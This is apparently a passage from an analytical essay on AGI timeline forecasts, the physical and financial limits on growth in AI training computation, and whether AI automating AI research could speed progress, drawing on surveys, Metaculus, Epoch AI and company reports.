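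Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Combining the two medians gives:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel's answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance only after that. The institute suspects that its experts are too cautious, because AI systems have been exceeding their forecasts on benchmarks.

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in California, which questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They also gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation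 consists of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time, yet the answers are 69 years apart. That difference can't come from evidence about hardware, because the researchers all had the same evidence.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus vary with the definition of AGI. Its list of AGI questions (July 2026) gives August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question requires, among other things, a machine that can assemble a model car from written instructions, which involves robotics.

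| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A transformative model | about 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI, with robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
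| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The later Metaculus system requires a robot and the institute's AGI does not, yet Metaculus users expect their system about 18 years before the institute's experts expect AGI. Metaculus users may follow AI more closely than the experts do, or may be more excited about it.

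The dates have also moved. O'Neill and colleagues note that the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026, so the expected wait fell from 42 years to six. Yudkowsky had mocked Cotra's median by citing an old joke, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that AI is always thirty years off. The Metaculus median no longer fits that pattern. One of the two Metaculus medians must be badly wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

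### Sixty-seven times or ten million times

Ten years of growth at two well-supported rates gives very different amounts of computing power:

- **The long record.** Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 1.65 years since 1945, which makes 2^(10 ÷ 1.65) ≈ 67 times in a decade.
- **Recent AI training.** The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which makes 5^10 ≈ 10 million times.

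The second figure is about 150,000 times the first, so hardware progress at its historical pace can't account for all of it. The rest has to come from longer training runs, chips specialised for AI, and spending. The first two can't contribute much more. Extending a 100-day run to a year would give a factor of nearly four, but the hardware for a longer run would be out of date before the run finished. Chips do roughly twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gives another factor of about four, leaving few bits to remove.

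Together these account for a factor of about 15, so spending would have to grow about 10,000-fold to make up the rest. A training run that costs $1 billion today would have to cost $10 trillion in ten years, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. No company could pay that much, and few governments would be willing to.

Even the growth rate over the past decade, for which researchers already have data, is uncertain. Alexander uses Epoch AI figures in which training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, while Genewein and colleagues give a rate of about fourfold. Over ten years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies computation by about 370,000, which is 27 times less than fivefold annual growth would.

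### What could stop the growth in computation

Korinek wrote in 2024 that training the leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that if the trend continued, a single training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If costs start at $500 million in 2024 and triple every year, they pass Cotra's ceiling of 1 per cent of American output, roughly $300 billion, in about 2030.

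So far the companies have kept paying. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four firms plan to invest 77 per cent more than they did in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would raise their annual spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the American economy. Their plans are therefore evidence of growth for the next year or two, but provide very little evidence about the 2030s.

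Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade. Their central estimates were:

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 |
| Production of chips | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

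Electricity is the tightest limit, and it allows a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. If training runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release, they would reach that size at the end of 2028. If they grew fourfold a year, they would reach it in late 2029. The data estimates are the least certain, because the supply of human writing grows slowly while developers can make more text with AI. Genewein and colleagues think developers may avoid a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world.

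The forecast for electricity assumed that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts would exist by 2030. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts, as the largest AI data centre in operation, so builders have almost reached the bottom of that range four years early. The International Energy Agency projected slower growth in the total electricity used by the world's data centres in *Energy and AI* (2025), from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, or about 15 per cent a year. AI training can grow much faster than this for a while by using better chips and a larger share of that electricity, but the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

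If developers reach these limits before building a transformative system, progress will slow and the chance of success in each later year will fall. Cotra's 2022 forecast shows such a decline. She gave a 50 per cent chance of a transformative system by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050, which implies only a 20 per cent chance over the following decade if none has been built by 2040.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing quotes him as predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is that some recent progress may be impossible to repeat. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Developers could quickly raise the thinking time from seconds to minutes because they had started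 from almost nothing. Raising it from one minute to 100 for everybody would require a hundred times as many chips, which would take five years if the supply grows 2.5-fold a year.

Training these models also uses computation inefficiently. A model learning to predict text receives feedback on every word, while one learning by solving problems may write 10,000 words and receive feedback only on whether the answer was right. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* estimates that this makes training between a thousand and a million times less efficient.

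Better algorithms weaken the argument about thinking time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in thinking would cost no more than before after two or three years, although some of the fall comes from price competition, which can't go on for ever. METR's figures showed no sign of slowing by February 2026. They rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 12 hours in six months, doubling about every 100 days. Ord's forecast is for 2027 onwards, so this doesn't refute it.

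AI would still get cheaper if progress at the frontier slowed. Genewein and colleagues calculate what happens if investment stops growing but improvements in chips and algorithms together keep cutting the cost of a given job to a quarter each year. Work that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. These lower costs would change the economy a great deal, even though they would not give machines new abilities.

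### Whether AI will speed up its own development

All these limits could matter less if AI systems took over AI research. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but if a quantity's growth rate rises as the quantity grows, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the previous one, infinitely many would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and point out that in real systems some obstacle normally slows it long before then.

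Companies claim that AI has begun to automate AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

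These figures and Amdahl's law, which applies to research as well as to processors, give a rough upper bound on the acceleration so far. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the remaining 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work. AI's share has risen very quickly, but the last tenth may contain the hardest parts, such as choosing which question to work on.

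An independent test suggests that it does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but the same gap between activity and results appears on a larger scale in ordinary software. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

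The measured pace of AI as a whole doesn't yet show the effect either. Epoch AI's index has climbed at a nearly steady rate since late 2024. If AI were already speeding up its own research strongly, the index should be accelerating. A weak effect could be hidden, however, since rising automation might be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. A company with a million automated researchers and no more chips than before would have many ideas waiting to be tested. Some of those researchers could work on making experiments need less computation, though forecasters disagree about how much less. In Davidson's model, the whole effect of AI speeding up research brought the median forward by ten years. The ordinary correction for faster algorithms and larger budgets then brought it forward by another thirteen.
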